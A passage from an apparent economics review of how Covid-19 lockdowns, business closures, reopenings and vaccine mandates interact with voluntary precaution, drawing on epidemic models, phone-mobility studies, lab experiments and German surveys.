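Fukuda and colleagues also argue that economists often misrepresent closures by modelling them as a lower transmission rate. People miss less by staying at home when restaurants and museums are shut, so models should treat a closure as a lower cost of distancing. They prove that a lower cost always reduces both the peak and the total number of infections. A closure of this kind crowds in voluntary precaution. In the worked example, if *k* is 0.5 and *c* falls by 40 percent, distancing rises from 0.50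 to 0.83 and exposure drops from 0.50 to 0.17.

### Closing workplaces while people control their social lives

Chakrabarti and colleagues study an order that covers only part of life: the government closes workplaces, and people decide how much to socialise. Before the epidemic, work and social life each account for half of infectious contacts. If everyone behaves alike, the number of new infections each day is

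β<sub>w</sub>λ²*SI* + β<sub>s</sub>α²*SI*

where λ is the share of work that stays open, α is the share of social life that people keep, and β<sub>w</sub> and β<sub>s</sub> are the transmission rates at work and in social life. Work and social life add separately to infections, so closing an office doesn't make a dinner with friends any safer that evening. People who think only about today's risk don't change their social lives when the closure begins. They relax later, if it lowers prevalence.

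This separation is an assumption. People who have spent the week alone at home may want company more than usual, which would add an immediate offset that the model leaves out.

In the model, the government can close at most 70 percent of the economy, because the rest is essential, and it expects a vaccine after one to two years. Each day without any social life costs a person about 22 percent of a day's wage. Under the best policy, the government closes about 40 percent of the economy for about 14 months, and people give up about 55 percent of their social lives at first and 50 percent by August 2021. Together these hold the reproduction number near one for almost 17 months, and about 350,000 Americans die.

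The researchers then removed parts of the response.

| Scenario | Work closed | Social life given up | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best lockdown | About 40% for 14 months | 50 to 55% until August 2021 | About 350,000 |
| No lockdown | None | Up to 90% at the peak | About 750,000 |
| No lockdown, more and better testing | None | Spread over a longer period | Under 400,000 |
| No private distancing | Up to 70% at the peak | None | Almost 800,000 |

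The lockdown crowds out a great deal of distancing at the peak but raises the total, because it keeps people at moderate risk for much longer. At the peak, people give up about half of their social lives with the lockdown and 90 percent without it. But without a lockdown, the epidemic is over by July 2020, when the population reaches herd immunity. Even if people had stayed at the 90 percent peak from March to the end of July, they would have given up about four and a half months' worth of social life, compared with about nine months' worth under the best lockdown.

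Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that, without a lockdown, the United States might have had about as many deaths as the roughly 750,000 it had suffered when they wrote. They add that this would require hospitals to cope with an extreme peak and people to understand the danger from the start. Both conditions are doubtful, so a real epidemic without a lockdown would probably kill more than 750,000 people.

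The experiment mentioned earlier raised the share of contacts the government controls from 40 to 90 percent. Deaths fell steeply even though people socialised more, partly because each closure prevented more infections and the government therefore imposed a stricter lockdown. When prevalence falls, people can relax only the precautions they still control.

Better testing leads both the government and the public to relax their precautions. In the model, the researchers raised testing to a million a day from the start and directed more of the tests at infected people. On average, the best lockdown became almost 40 percent less strict and people distanced about 20 percent less. When the researchers improved only the targeting of tests, deaths stayed about the same or rose slightly, because the government used the improvement to reopen more of the economy. Anyone looking only at deaths would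 therefore miss the benefit of better targeting.

The government in this model may rely too much on private caution. It aims to maximize economic output and the number of survivors, but it doesn't count what people lose by staying away from their friends. A government that counted this loss might choose a different balance between closing workplaces and relying on people to socialize less.

### Why a lockdown can make people more careful

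Lower prevalence gives people a reason to relax, but it can also make them more careful, because avoiding infection today is worth more to someone who has a good chance of avoiding it altogether. People who expect to catch the disease anyway may stop taking precautions, which economists call fatalism. A lockdown that lowers the risk people can't avoid on their own may weaken this fatalism.

Dasaratha calculates how strong the effect can be when people think ahead. The net loss from an infection takes into account the later infection the person might have had instead. It always exceeds the full loss multiplied by the person's chance of escaping the disease if nobody distanced. With an initial reproduction number of 2.5 and no distancing, 88 percent of people eventually catch the disease, so the net loss could in principle be as low as 12 percent of the full loss.

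Closing workplaces can give people more reason to avoid infection in their social lives. Suppose an employee has a 60 percent chance of catching the disease at work before the epidemic ends. Avoiding infection at a party prevents an illness only in the 40 percent of cases where the employee would have escaped it at work. If the government closes 40 percent of workplaces, infectious contacts at work fall by 64 percent, and the chance of infection there falls from 60 to 28 percent. Avoiding infection at the party now prevents an illness in 72 percent of cases, so at the same prevalence the employee has almost twice as much reason to stay away.

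Fatalism can come from risks unrelated to the epidemic. In the model by Brotherhood and colleagues, a higher chance of dying soon from other causes makes the old less careful than they would otherwise be. When the researchers gave them the same natural death rate as the young, they took more precautions, and their deaths from the disease fell from 9.76 to 8.85 per 1,000.

In Brotherhood and colleagues' model, testing without isolation leads to more deaths than no testing at all, because people who test positive no longer need to avoid infection and so go out more. This result depends on the assumption that people are selfish. In an earlier version of the model, in which people also cared about others, testing could help even without isolation.

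A vaccine date matters for the same reason. Suppose people face a 5 percent risk of infection each month. Their chance of staying uninfected until the vaccine arrives is 54 percent if it is a year away and 90 percent if it is two months away, so avoiding infection today is worth considerably more when the vaccine is close.

Chakrabarti and colleagues find a small effect of this kind near the end of their simulated epidemic. As the vaccine becomes very likely, the government starts to reopen workplaces, and people briefly distance more before they return to normal life. They do so because reopening makes prevalence harder to control and, with a vaccine so close, keeping their distance a little longer is worthwhile.

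Precautions can also be complements when people enjoy going out more if others go out too, a case Dasaratha considers. A cap that keeps some people at home then makes going out less attractive to the rest, which works against the usual crowding out. With masks, the same preference makes the offset larger, because each person who returns to a café gives others a reason to return. In the same population, an order that limits activity can therefore increase voluntary distancing, while one that makes activity safer reduces it.

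### Orders that people expect to end early

An order weakens fatalism only if people believe it will last. In the example with a 5 percent monthly risk of infection and a vaccine a year away, people who looked only at today's risk would cut their distancing by half if an order halved that risk.

| What people expect | Chance of escaping infection until the vaccine | Change in private distancing |
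|---|---|---|
| No order | 54% | None |
| Order lasts two months | 57% | −47% |
| Order lasts until the vaccine | 74% | −32% |

The calculation assumes that distancing is proportional to today's risk times the chance of avoiding infection later. An order that people expect to end after two months hardly changes that chance, so it crowds out almost as much distancing as it would if people were shortsighted. One they expect to last until a vaccine arrives crowds out less. If the vaccine were three years away, such an order would make people distance about 27 percent more than with no order, because their chance of avoiding infection would rise from 16 to 40 percent.

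The real prospects under a short order may be worse than in the table, because the risk doesn't simply return to its old level. Dasaratha notes that a strict lockdown produces a second wave if the government lifts it too early, since few people have become immune by then. People have good reason to expect this second wave.

Phelan and Toda were thinking of governments that acted slowly and might be unable to keep restrictions in place because voters opposed them. A government that can enforce only a short lockdown benefits only by restraining people who don't know they are infected.

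Phelan and Toda conclude that tests or symptoms identified only about one in five Covid-19 infections, because about 0.27 percent of all infected people die, compared with about 1.33 percent of confirmed cases. They still find that quarantining known cases is effective.

When a vaccine is expected soon, the best lockdown in their model continues after people stop distancing voluntarily. All distancing in that final period comes from the order, so a government that is losing the power to enforce its rules will find this part of the lockdown the hardest to sustain.

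## Pandemic mobility data: orders, fear and reopening

Movement fell after most US stay-at-home orders in the spring of 2020, but fear of the virus would have caused some of that fall anyway. Researchers have separated the effects of orders and fear mainly by comparing places with different rules.

### Businesses on either side of a border

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used location data from about 45 million phones to count visits to 2.25 million US businesses between March 1 and May 16, 2020. They compared businesses within the same commuting zone, an area where people live and work, when only some were under a stay-at-home order. Illinois, for example, issued its order on March 20, while Wisconsin waited until the following week. In the Quad Cities, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island were under an order, but Davenport and Bettendorf, across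 the border in Iowa, never were.

People on both sides of such a border face much the same risk and hear much the same news. The estimated effect of an order is far smaller when the comparison accounts for this.

| What the comparison allows for | Estimated fall in visits due to an order |
|---|---|
| Differences between businesses | 51% |
| The same, plus Covid-19 deaths in the county | 42% |
| The same, plus everything that affects the whole commuting zone in a given week | 7% |

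In the simplest comparison, orders appear to account for most of the collapse in visits, because the outbreak frightened people at the same time as it led governments to act.

Visits fell by 60 percent between the start of March and the middle of April. Goolsbee and Syverson attribute about 7 of these 60 percentage points to orders. More precisely, they estimate that an order removed 7 percent of the visits that would have remained without it, so the effect is smaller as a share of normal traffic. For example, if visits in a town fell to 41 percent of normal under an order, they would have fallen to about 44 percent without one.

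The estimate is almost the same whether the place across the border never had an order or had one at a different time. Visits didn't rise in the week before an order, and customers didn't travel farther once it began, which suggests that early shopping and trips across the border didn't exaggerate the order's effect.

People seem to have stayed away from businesses mainly out of fear, since they avoided the busier ones more. At the low point, traffic was down by more than 70 percent at the busiest fifth of businesses in each industry, but by only about 45 percent at the least busy fifth.

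Orders had a larger effect on where people went. Restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits there by almost 30 percent but raised visits to grocers and other food shops by 27 percent. A study of restaurants alone would miss this offset. The offset is probably smaller for infections than for visits, since buying groceries tends to be less risky than eating in a crowded dining room.

### What counts as a private response

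*Private Precaution and Public Restrictions* (Cronin and Evans, 2020) estimated how much each cause contributed to the decline in movement. It used phone data from the same company to track visits in six industries and the share of phones that stayed at home all day. The national trends in all seven measures changed between March 8 and 14, and no state or county had a stay-at-home order on March 15.

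They then estimated how movement in each county changed in the days after each type of order, allowing for the national trend and for the county's first case and first death. They used these estimates to predict how much people would have moved without the orders. The table covers the period up to 25 days after a state of emergency began. The last three columns show how much of the total change each cause explains.

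| | Total change | Restrictive orders | Emergency declarations | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-essential retail | −60% | 26% | 16% | 58% |
| Essential retail | −34% | 49% | 28% | 23% |
| Entertainment | −70% | 19% | 7% | 73% |
| Hotels | −75% | 17% | 16% | 67% |
| Restaurants | −65% | 19% | 9% | 72% |
| Business services | −60% | 22% | 12% | 66% |
| Phones at home all day | +17 points | 73% | 16% | 11% |

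Cronin and Evans count everything except restrictive orders as the private response. By this measure, private behaviour explains 74 to 83 percent of the decline in five industries, about half of the decline in essential retail, and 27 percent of the rise in staying at home all day.

An emergency declaration gives a government money and powers but restricts nobody, so people who stayed at home because of one did so voluntarily, though they were still responding to government action. An estimate of how people would have behaved without any government action therefore has to exclude the effect of declarations. Excluding it lowers the private share in essential retail from 51 to 23 percent.

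The private response also includes decisions by companies and universities. Google and Microsoft had told their staff to work from home by March 6, and Macy's closed all its stores on March 17. Customers who stopped going to Macy's that week had no choice, even where it was still legal to go.

Orders mattered most for the hardest cutbacks. Most people can skip a restaurant meal, but parents can rarely stay at home all day while their children are in school. School closures alone explain 27 percent of the increase in staying at home all day. This fits the assumption in many epidemic models that people first give up the outings they value least.

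The effects of orders and fear are harder to separate than the percentages suggest. The average county, weighted by population, recorded its first death just three days after its stay-at-home order began. When Cronin and Evans did not account for the timing of first cases and deaths, the estimated effects of stay-at-home orders rose by 60 percent on average.

### Why a large voluntary share doesn't show crowding out

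A large voluntary share means people would have done most of the distancing without an order. The share doesn't measure whether they relaxed their own precautions once the order came, so it can be large even if there is no crowding out.

Suppose visits fall by 55 points in a town without an order and by 60 points in an otherwise identical town with one. An analyst would attribute 55 of the 60 points, or 92 percent, to voluntary precaution. To calculate the offset rate, the analyst would also need to know how far visits would have fallen under the order if people had kept up all their voluntary precautions.

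| Fall the order would add if nobody relaxed | Voluntary fall under the order | Total fall | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 56 points | 60 points | −25% |
| 5 points | 55 points | 60 points | 0% |
| 10 points | 50 points | 60 points | 50% |
| 25 points | 35 points | 60 points | 80% |

All four rows fit the same data. The order's net effect was 5 points, but the comparison can't distinguish the full effect of a mild order from the effect of a strict one after people took fewer precautions of their own. The order may also have required no more than most people were already doing.

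Goolsbee and Syverson found fewer visits where an order was in force. Any drop in voluntary precaution within the commuting zone therefore offset less than 100 percent of the order's effect on visits, so the order did not backfire by that measure. Phone data can't show whether people were also less careful during the visits they still made, for example about wearing masks.

Restrictions can still be useful even when much of the precaution is voluntary. In an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Syverson points out that the usual case for them still holds, because people don't fully count the harm of infecting others.

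### Looking for a change in voluntary behaviour

To measure crowding out, researchers need to see how voluntary precaution changes when an order starts or ends. Border comparisons come close, but they miss much of the effect in the epidemic models, where people take fewer precautions because an order lowers prevalence. People in Moline and Davenport share workplaces and shops, so an order that reduces infections in one town probably also reduces them in the other. If people in both towns then go out more by the same amount, the difference between the towns doesn't change, and the estimate misses the drop in precaution.

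The same problem can hide crowding-in. An order in Illinois may also alarm people in Iowa into staying home, so comparing the two states would understate the order's effect.

Comparing whole countries can capture more of these effects. The economists Adam Sheridan, Asger Lau Andersen, Emil Toft Hansen and Niels Johannesen used bank transactions to compare spending in Denmark, which closed many businesses by law, with spending in Sweden, which didn't. The two outbreaks began at almost the same time, with Sweden reporting its hundredth case on March 6, 2020, and Denmark on March 9, according to *The effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the demand for health care*.

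The University of Copenhagen's *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity* (2020) reports that spending fell by about 25 percent in Sweden and by 4 percentage points more in Denmark. Young Danes cut their spending by around 10 percent more than young Swedes, but elderly Danes cut theirs by around 5 percent less than elderly Swedes.

Older people were more cautious in the country with the looser rules, which is the most direct sign of crowding out in these studies. The researchers attribute this to the Danish restrictions keeping young people out of places such as bars and restaurants, which probably reduced infections and made it safer for older people to go out. Brotherhood and colleagues' model predicts the same pattern. In Denmark, as in the model, young people cut back enough to outweigh the change among older people.

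Sweden still had a policy. *Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle* reports that it relied mostly on guidelines and recommendations, while Denmark made more use of laws and executive orders. The comparison therefore measures the effect of laws relative to advice, and any advice that affected older Swedes more than older Danes would widen the gap between the two groups. Spending is also an imperfect measure of contact, since people can shop online. With only two countries, the researchers must assume that spending would have followed the same path in both if Denmark had imposed no restrictions.

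*Measuring voluntary and policy-induced social distancing behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Malik and colleagues, 2021) compares the effect of an order with the effect of rising case numbers, using data on the time Americans spent at home. An order increased time at home by the same amount as 29 additional local cases, and the median county had about two cases when its order began.

Yan and colleagues note that one can view such an order as either displacing or bringing forward the voluntary response that would have come as cases rose. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, cases grow by 30 percent a day when nobody reacts, which would take a county from 2 cases to 31 in about ten days. An order that only brings the response forward by ten days can still prevent many infections, because each early case leads to others. A study that began two weeks after the order might find no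 effect on behaviour, even though the order had slowed the epidemic.

Researchers can also test whether people respond less to local outbreaks when an order is in force. Besley and Dray (2022), in *Pandemic responsiveness*, used data from about 20 million American smartphones and found that people distanced more when local cases and deaths rose. This response was stronger where public measures restricted movement, which suggests that the measures crowded in voluntary precaution.

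But this test can understate or overstate voluntary caution. Someone who already stays at home all day because of an order can't spend more time there when cases rise. Their measured response to cases drops to zero, even though they are as careful as they would have been without the order. The same measurement problem arose with the firm that inspected its machines more often than the law required. Police may also enforce an order more strictly during a local outbreak, and the extra compliance would then look like voluntary caution.

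### Reopening as a signal of safety

If an order only restricts behaviour, lifting it should undo what imposing it did. Goolsbee and Syverson found roughly this. Visits fell by 8 percent when orders began and rose by 5 percent when they ended, a difference within the margin of error. In their extended study, visits rose by about 8 percent where orders ended in the summer of 2020 and fell by about 9 percent where states brought in new orders or advisories later that year.

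Glaeser, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Deregulation*, found a very different pattern in restaurants. They compared states before and after each rule change, adjusting for the national trend and local case counts. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with each state's average activity in December 2019 set to 100%.

| | Stay-at-home order | Reopening |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to all places | −2.6 | +4.1 |
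| Visits to all restaurants | −1.6 | +8.9 |
| Visits to full-service restaurants and bars | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Restaurant reservations on Yelp | +5.0 | +24.9 |
| Takeout and delivery orders on Yelp | +3.7 | +16.1 |
| Views of restaurant pages on Yelp | −0.5 | +7.7 |

For the last four measures, the effect of imposing an order is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People had largely stopped eating out by the time the orders came.

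Glaeser and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which people infer from reopening that going out has become safer. Before the lockdown, the public knows as much about the risk as the government does. During the lockdown, nobody eats out, so people stop learning about the risk from experience, while the government still receives private information. People therefore take the decision to reopen as a sign of what the government has learned.

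Suppose, for example, that the value of a restaurant meal is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population, and people go if the meal is worth more to them than the harm they expect. The expected harm is 0.1 when the risk is low and 0.8 when it is high. In each period, a high risk has a 20 percent chance of becoming low permanently.

In normal times, 90 percent of people eat out. When they learn that the risk was high in the last period, they expect a harm of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.66, and only 34 percent go. The government then closes restaurants for a period. How many people return afterwards depends on in what conditions they think the government would reopen restaurants.

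| When the government reopens | Expected harm after reopening | Share of people who eat out |
|---|---|---|
| Only if the risk has fallen | 0.10 | 90% |
| Always if the risk has fallen, half the time if it hasn't | 0.47 | 53% |
| Always | 0.55 | 45% |

If the government reopens only when the news is good, people return to normal at once. If it reopens whatever the news, they learn nothing from the decision. Slightly more of them go out than before the lockdown, but only because the risk has had more time to fall.

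A government that sometimes reopens despite bad news misleads people. In the example, 53 percent eat out after it reopens, but only 34 percent would if they knew what the government knew. In the model, politicians confident of re-election avoid this gamble, but those who expect to lose without a major success may take it.

To test this, Glaeser and colleagues divided states by whether the growth in cases was slowing or accelerating around the time of reopening. Restaurant visits rose in both groups, with no sign that the groups diverged. Cases later grew faster in the states where growth had been accelerating, so people there may have wrongly taken reopening as a sign of safety.

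### Other explanations for the rush back to restaurants

Some of the asymmetry could arise even if people learned nothing from the decision to lift the orders. In late March, most people were avoiding restaurants anyway, so the orders changed little. By May, many people wanted to go out again and the orders were stopping them, so lifting the orders would have a large effect. Reservations could hardly recover until restaurants could seat guests. The similar increase in visits in both groups of states also fits this explanation, since people may have been tired of staying at home.

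The increase in takeout and delivery is better evidence for a signal, because neither required permission to serve customers on the premises. But some restaurants may have closed completely during the lockdown and resumed takeout only when they could also reopen their dining rooms.

Political differences complicate the comparison further. In an April 2020 Gallup poll, 73 percent of Democrats but only 36 percent of Republicans said they were worried about catching the virus. After reopening, visits to full-service restaurants rose nearly twice as much in a state whose Republican vote share was one standard deviation above average as in an average state. Less worried people may have been more ready to believe a signal of safety, or they may have wanted to go out all along.

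Glaeser and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Goolsbee and Syverson's to their own focus on restaurants, where perceived risk matters more than in most other businesses. The difference in method may also contribute. If people on both sides of a state border take a reopening as good news, comparing the two sides won't show the effect of that signal, while comparing whole states will show more of it.

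An order that ends for reasons unrelated to the virus would help to separate the effect of the restriction from the effect of what the order signals about the danger. Wisconsin came close to this on May 13, 2020, when its Supreme Court struck down the state's order by four votes to three. The ruling was about whether the order was lawful, so it gave people little information about whether it was safe to go out.

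Guo (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Wisconsin Supreme Court Ruling*, compared Wisconsin in the two weeks after the ruling with states where non-essential businesses were still closed. The number of small businesses open rose by 7.8 percentage points more in Wisconsin, and their net revenue by 4.6 points more. So the order had been holding back some activity, and ending it had an effect even though officials had not judged that the danger had passed. These increases are much smaller than the increase in restaurant reservations, but they cover all kinds of small businesses, so the gap doesn't measure the strength of the signal.

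Imposing a rule can also give people information, although Glaeser and colleagues' model assumes that it doesn't. Cronin and Evans attribute about half the decline in essential shopping to restrictive orders, even though the orders allowed such shopping. They suggest that people learned from the orders how serious the local outbreak was. That would be crowding in, because people became more careful about an activity that was still legal.

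If mandates inform people about danger, the drop in precaution when one ends is a poor measure of how much it had added. Suppose people take 10 units of precaution without an order. An order adds 4 units, and its warning leads people to add 1 more voluntarily, for a total of 15. When the government lifts the order, people take this as a sign of safety and reduce their voluntary precaution from 11 units to 7. Total precaution falls by 8 units, although the order had raised it by only 5, and people are now less careful than if there had never been an order. A government that lifts a rule because it is too burdensome, while the danger remains, can limit this drop by saying so.

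## Experiments and surveys on precaution under compulsion

In the epidemic models, an order changes the risks people face but not how much they care about avoiding infection or protecting others. Compulsion may also change what people want to do. Someone who gladly wore a mask to protect the neighbours may resent an order to wear one, and wear it only when somebody is checking. Economists call this loss of willingness "motivational crowding out", and they call a negative reaction to compulsion itself "control aversion".

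Risk compensation differs from motivational crowding out in that people take more risk because they feel safer, as in the earlier calculation where masks lead people to go out more. It doesn't depend on compulsion, because someone who chooses to wear a mask may relax as much as someone who has to. A mask mandate can cause both responses at once. Researchers test for motivational crowding out by comparing a voluntary measure with the same measure under compulsion, and for risk compensation by comparing behaviour with and without the protection.

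### When a minimum lowers effort

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) showed in a laboratory experiment that requiring people to give a minimum amount can make them give less. One participant, the agent, received 120 units of money and decided how many to give to another, the principal. The experimenters doubled the amount given. The principal could require a minimum or leave the agent free to choose. Agents stated how much they would give in each case.

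| Minimum the principal could require | Average gift when free | Average gift when the principal required the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

The average fell under each minimum, though it would have risen if the agents had still wanted to give as much as before. It fell most under the lowest minimum, which forced very little out of selfish agents but still discouraged generous ones. The highest minimum forced out enough to offset nearly all the voluntary giving it discouraged.

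The effect seems to be real but often smaller than in the original experiment. *Hidden costs of control*, by Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012), repeated that experiment four times with the two lower minimums. Many agents again gave less when the principal required a minimum, but usually not by enough for the requirement to backfire significantly. It did backfire when the researchers paid participants a flat fee, which made the choices hypothetical. People may therefore overstate their resistance to control when nothing is at stake, which is a reason to treat surveys with caution.

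### Fines for late parents

A penalty can also reduce the behaviour it is meant to encourage. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents arrived after closing time. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than three dollars, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later.

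| Average late pickups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. The best-known explanation is that the fine turned an obligation to the teachers into a service that parents could buy. The 10-shekel fine was also a reasonable price, since babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so it would have paid for 30 to 40 minutes of babysitting, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

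Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't involve any change in parents' consciences. The contract didn't cover lateness, so parents might have feared that the centre would eventually exclude their child. When the fine was introduced, they might have inferred that a small payment was the worst that could happen. Lateness rose gradually over three to four weeks, as it would if parents were testing whether anything worse followed. Removing the fine didn't make them fear exclusion again.

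In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) again found the same pattern in another ten centres, this time recording each family separately. Lateness rose more among families who had often been late before the fine, so much of the increase came from parents whose sense of obligation was probably already weak.

In Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, by contrast, late pickups fell after the town introduced penalties at its 32 children's centres in January 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports a drop from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had consulted parents and explained how lateness affected the staff. The penalty rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude children as a last resort, so parents had no reason to think that a small payment was the worst that could happen. A comparison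 of two years can't show which of these features mattered, or rule out that other changes in the town caused the fall.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people recruited online. Participants expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and their moral views of lateness didn't shift in the way the price explanation predicts. But people may misjudge how they would behave after several weeks of paying a fine, so this is weaker evidence than the records of actual pickups.

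### German support for voluntary and compulsory measures

The most detailed evidence on control aversion in the pandemic comes from Germany. Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, surveyed 4,799 people in April and May 2020 about five precautions. Respondents rated how far they would agree to take each precaution if the government strongly recommended it, and if it made the precaution compulsory and checked compliance.

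Compulsion reduced support most for a contact-tracing app, which warns users that they may have been near an infected person. The share who fully agreed to use it fell from 36 to 18 percent, and the share who didn't agree at all rose from 22 to 41 percent. Forty percent of respondents agreed less under compulsion, and 12 percent agreed more. Support also fell for vaccination and for limiting contacts. For masks and travel limits, positive and negative reactions cancelled out.

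People who distrusted the government were more control-averse on all five measures, though the relationship was modest. One standard deviation more distrust was associated with 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations more control aversion for contacts, travel and masks. People who trusted their fellow citizens were also more control-averse, perhaps because they thought compulsion unnecessary or took it as a sign that the government distrusted them. Older East Germans, who had grown up under a coercive state, reacted less negatively than older West Germans to every measure except masks.

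The survey measured whether people were happy to take a precaution, which Schmelz deliberately kept separate from whether they would obey the law. A person who resents a mask order may still wear a mask. The answers about voluntary use of the app were accurate. Within six weeks of its launch, downloads equalled about 37 percent of suitable phones, almost exactly the share of respondents who had fully agreed to use it. Germany never made the app compulsory, so the answers about compulsory use could not be checked in the same way.

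Some people become more willing to follow a measure when it is compulsory because they don't want to make sacrifices while others do nothing. In experiments where each player can contribute to a fund that benefits everyone, contributions usually start high and then decline if nobody can punish those who give nothing. Voluntary precaution may decline in the same way, so its level just before a mandate can overstate how much precaution people would have kept taking without one. Schmelz therefore favours enforcement for masks and travel limits, where others can see who complies and people have to cooperate repeatedly, but not for the app or vaccination.

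### How support changed during the pandemic

Opposition to compulsory vaccination grew as the epidemic worsened. Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, compared the answers of 2,653 Germans in spring 2020 with their answers that autumn, when daily infections were about 15 times higher. The share who fully agreed to get vaccinated under a mandate fell from 44 to 28 percent, while support for voluntary vaccination hardly changed. People who lost trust in public institutions were more likely to withdraw their support, but average trust stayed high, so falling trust can't explain the overall change.

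Compulsion may also hide information that people would otherwise get from one another. Someone whose neighbours choose to be vaccinated learns that those neighbours trust the vaccine, but learns much less if they had no choice. Schmelz and Bowles build this into a model in which willingness to be vaccinated rises with the share already vaccinated, and rises faster when vaccination is voluntary.

Suppose that 30 percent of people initially want a voluntary vaccine, and that another 6 percent of the population become willing for every 10-point rise in coverage. Coverage then reaches 75 percent. Under a mandate, suppose those figures fall to 25 percent and 5 percent. Without effective enforcement, coverage stops at 50 percent. To reach 75 percent, the government would have to vaccinate one person in eight against their will. A small initial loss of willingness can therefore greatly reduce coverage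 if a mandate is hard to enforce, although strict enforcement could raise coverage above the level a voluntary campaign would achieve.

A mandate reduces willingness less once most willing people have taken the precaution. Schmelz and Bowles (2022), in *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, used a third survey from May 2021 to estimate the effect of a mandate in late July, when 73 percent of German adults had received at least one dose. They calculated that it would have had little net effect on the attitudes of the adults who were still unvaccinated. An earlier mandate might have done more harm. Of the 2,018 people who answered all three surveys, 16.5 percent opposed compulsory vaccination every time, compared with 3.3 percent who opposed voluntary vaccination every time. Three quarters of those who always opposed compulsory vaccination had been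 willing to get vaccinated voluntarily in at least one survey.

If a vaccine's protection fades, however, people have to be willing to get further doses. Schmelz and Bowles warn that a mandate could reduce that willingness among people who promptly got their first two doses.

*An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) reports the newest survey, of 3,306 Germans. People again agreed less on average with measures that were compulsory, but those who were convinced that masks and travel limits worked agreed more when these were compulsory, which is crowding in, at least of attitudes. This doesn't prove that persuading people that a rule works would make them welcome it, because those who dislike a rule may prefer to believe that it doesn't work.

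Reactions were more negative to climate rules, especially those on personal matters. For example, 63 percent agreed to heat their living rooms to no more than 21°C if this was voluntary, but only 25 percent if it was compulsory. For room temperature and meat consumption, belief in the policy's effectiveness didn't reduce control aversion.

### Vaccine mandates and other vaccinations

Vaccine mandates generally increased uptake of the required vaccines, regardless of how people felt about the mandates. Alexander Karaivanov and co-authors (2022), in *COVID-19 vaccination mandates and vaccine uptake*, compared Canadian provinces that announced at different times that restaurants and other venues would require vaccine certificates. They found that weekly first doses rose by more than 60 percent after an announcement.

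Mandates for US health workers had smaller but still useful effects. *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers* reports that vaccination rose by 2.9 to 6.0 percentage points, where 84 to 88 percent of workers were already vaccinated. The mandates therefore led at least a sixth of the remaining workers to get vaccinated within four weeks of the announcement.

Stricter mandates may increase vaccination more. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, a review of 45 studies, describes research by McGarry and others on nursing-home staff. Vaccination rose by 5.4 percentage points in states with a strict mandate and by 2.2 points in states where staff could take regular tests instead, though the margins of error overlap.

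These gains could still come at the expense of precautions that remain voluntary. In 2024 Stephen Rains and Adam Richards reported that US states with Covid-19 vaccine mandates had lower uptake of boosters and flu vaccines than states that banned them. They attributed the difference to the policies. If they are right, this is a clear case of a rule crowding out precautions it doesn't cover.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, reran Rains and Richards's analysis, which had compared states with the same Covid-19 vaccination rate. Without this adjustment, the relationship between mandates and later vaccination reversed.

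| Estimated relationship with a state mandate | Adjusted for the Covid-19 vaccination rate | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 boosters | −0.072 | +0.045 |
| Adult flu vaccination | −0.119 | +0.058 |
| Child flu vaccination | −0.179 | +0.079 |

The adjustment can make a mandate appear to have a negative effect when it has none. Suppose 60 percent of people in each of two states have the Covid-19 vaccine. In the state without a mandate, all 60 percent wanted it. In the other, 50 percent wanted it and another 10 percent got it because of the mandate. If everyone who wanted the Covid-19 vaccine also gets a flu vaccine and nobody else does, flu vaccination is 60 percent in the first state and 50 percent in the second. The mandate appears to have cut flu vaccination by 10 percentage points, although it had no effect.

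The positive figures also do not show that mandates encouraged other vaccinations, because states that favoured vaccination were probably more likely to adopt a mandate. Fitzgerald therefore rejects a causal reading of either set of estimates. The estimates do not show whether mandates displaced other vaccinations. A better test would track flu vaccination in the same people before and after a mandate applied to them.

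If the threat of compulsion makes people resist, removing the threat might make them more willing. *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors* (Brosi, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested this with bans on proof-of-vaccination requirements in 21 US states, comparing counties within 150 miles of a state border. In the eight weeks after governors imposed bans by executive order, weekly first doses rose about 38 to 44 percent more than in nearby counties without a ban.

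But the effect was not significant across all the bans, or for those that state legislatures passed. Brosi and colleagues suggest that executive orders sent a stronger signal that people were free to choose. The increase was concentrated in places with more Trump voters and more reluctance to get vaccinated. Some of these orders came in April 2021, when states were opening vaccination to all adults on different dates, which could also have caused a temporary increase. So the evidence that bans restored willingness is suggestive at most.

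### Masks, distance and trips from home

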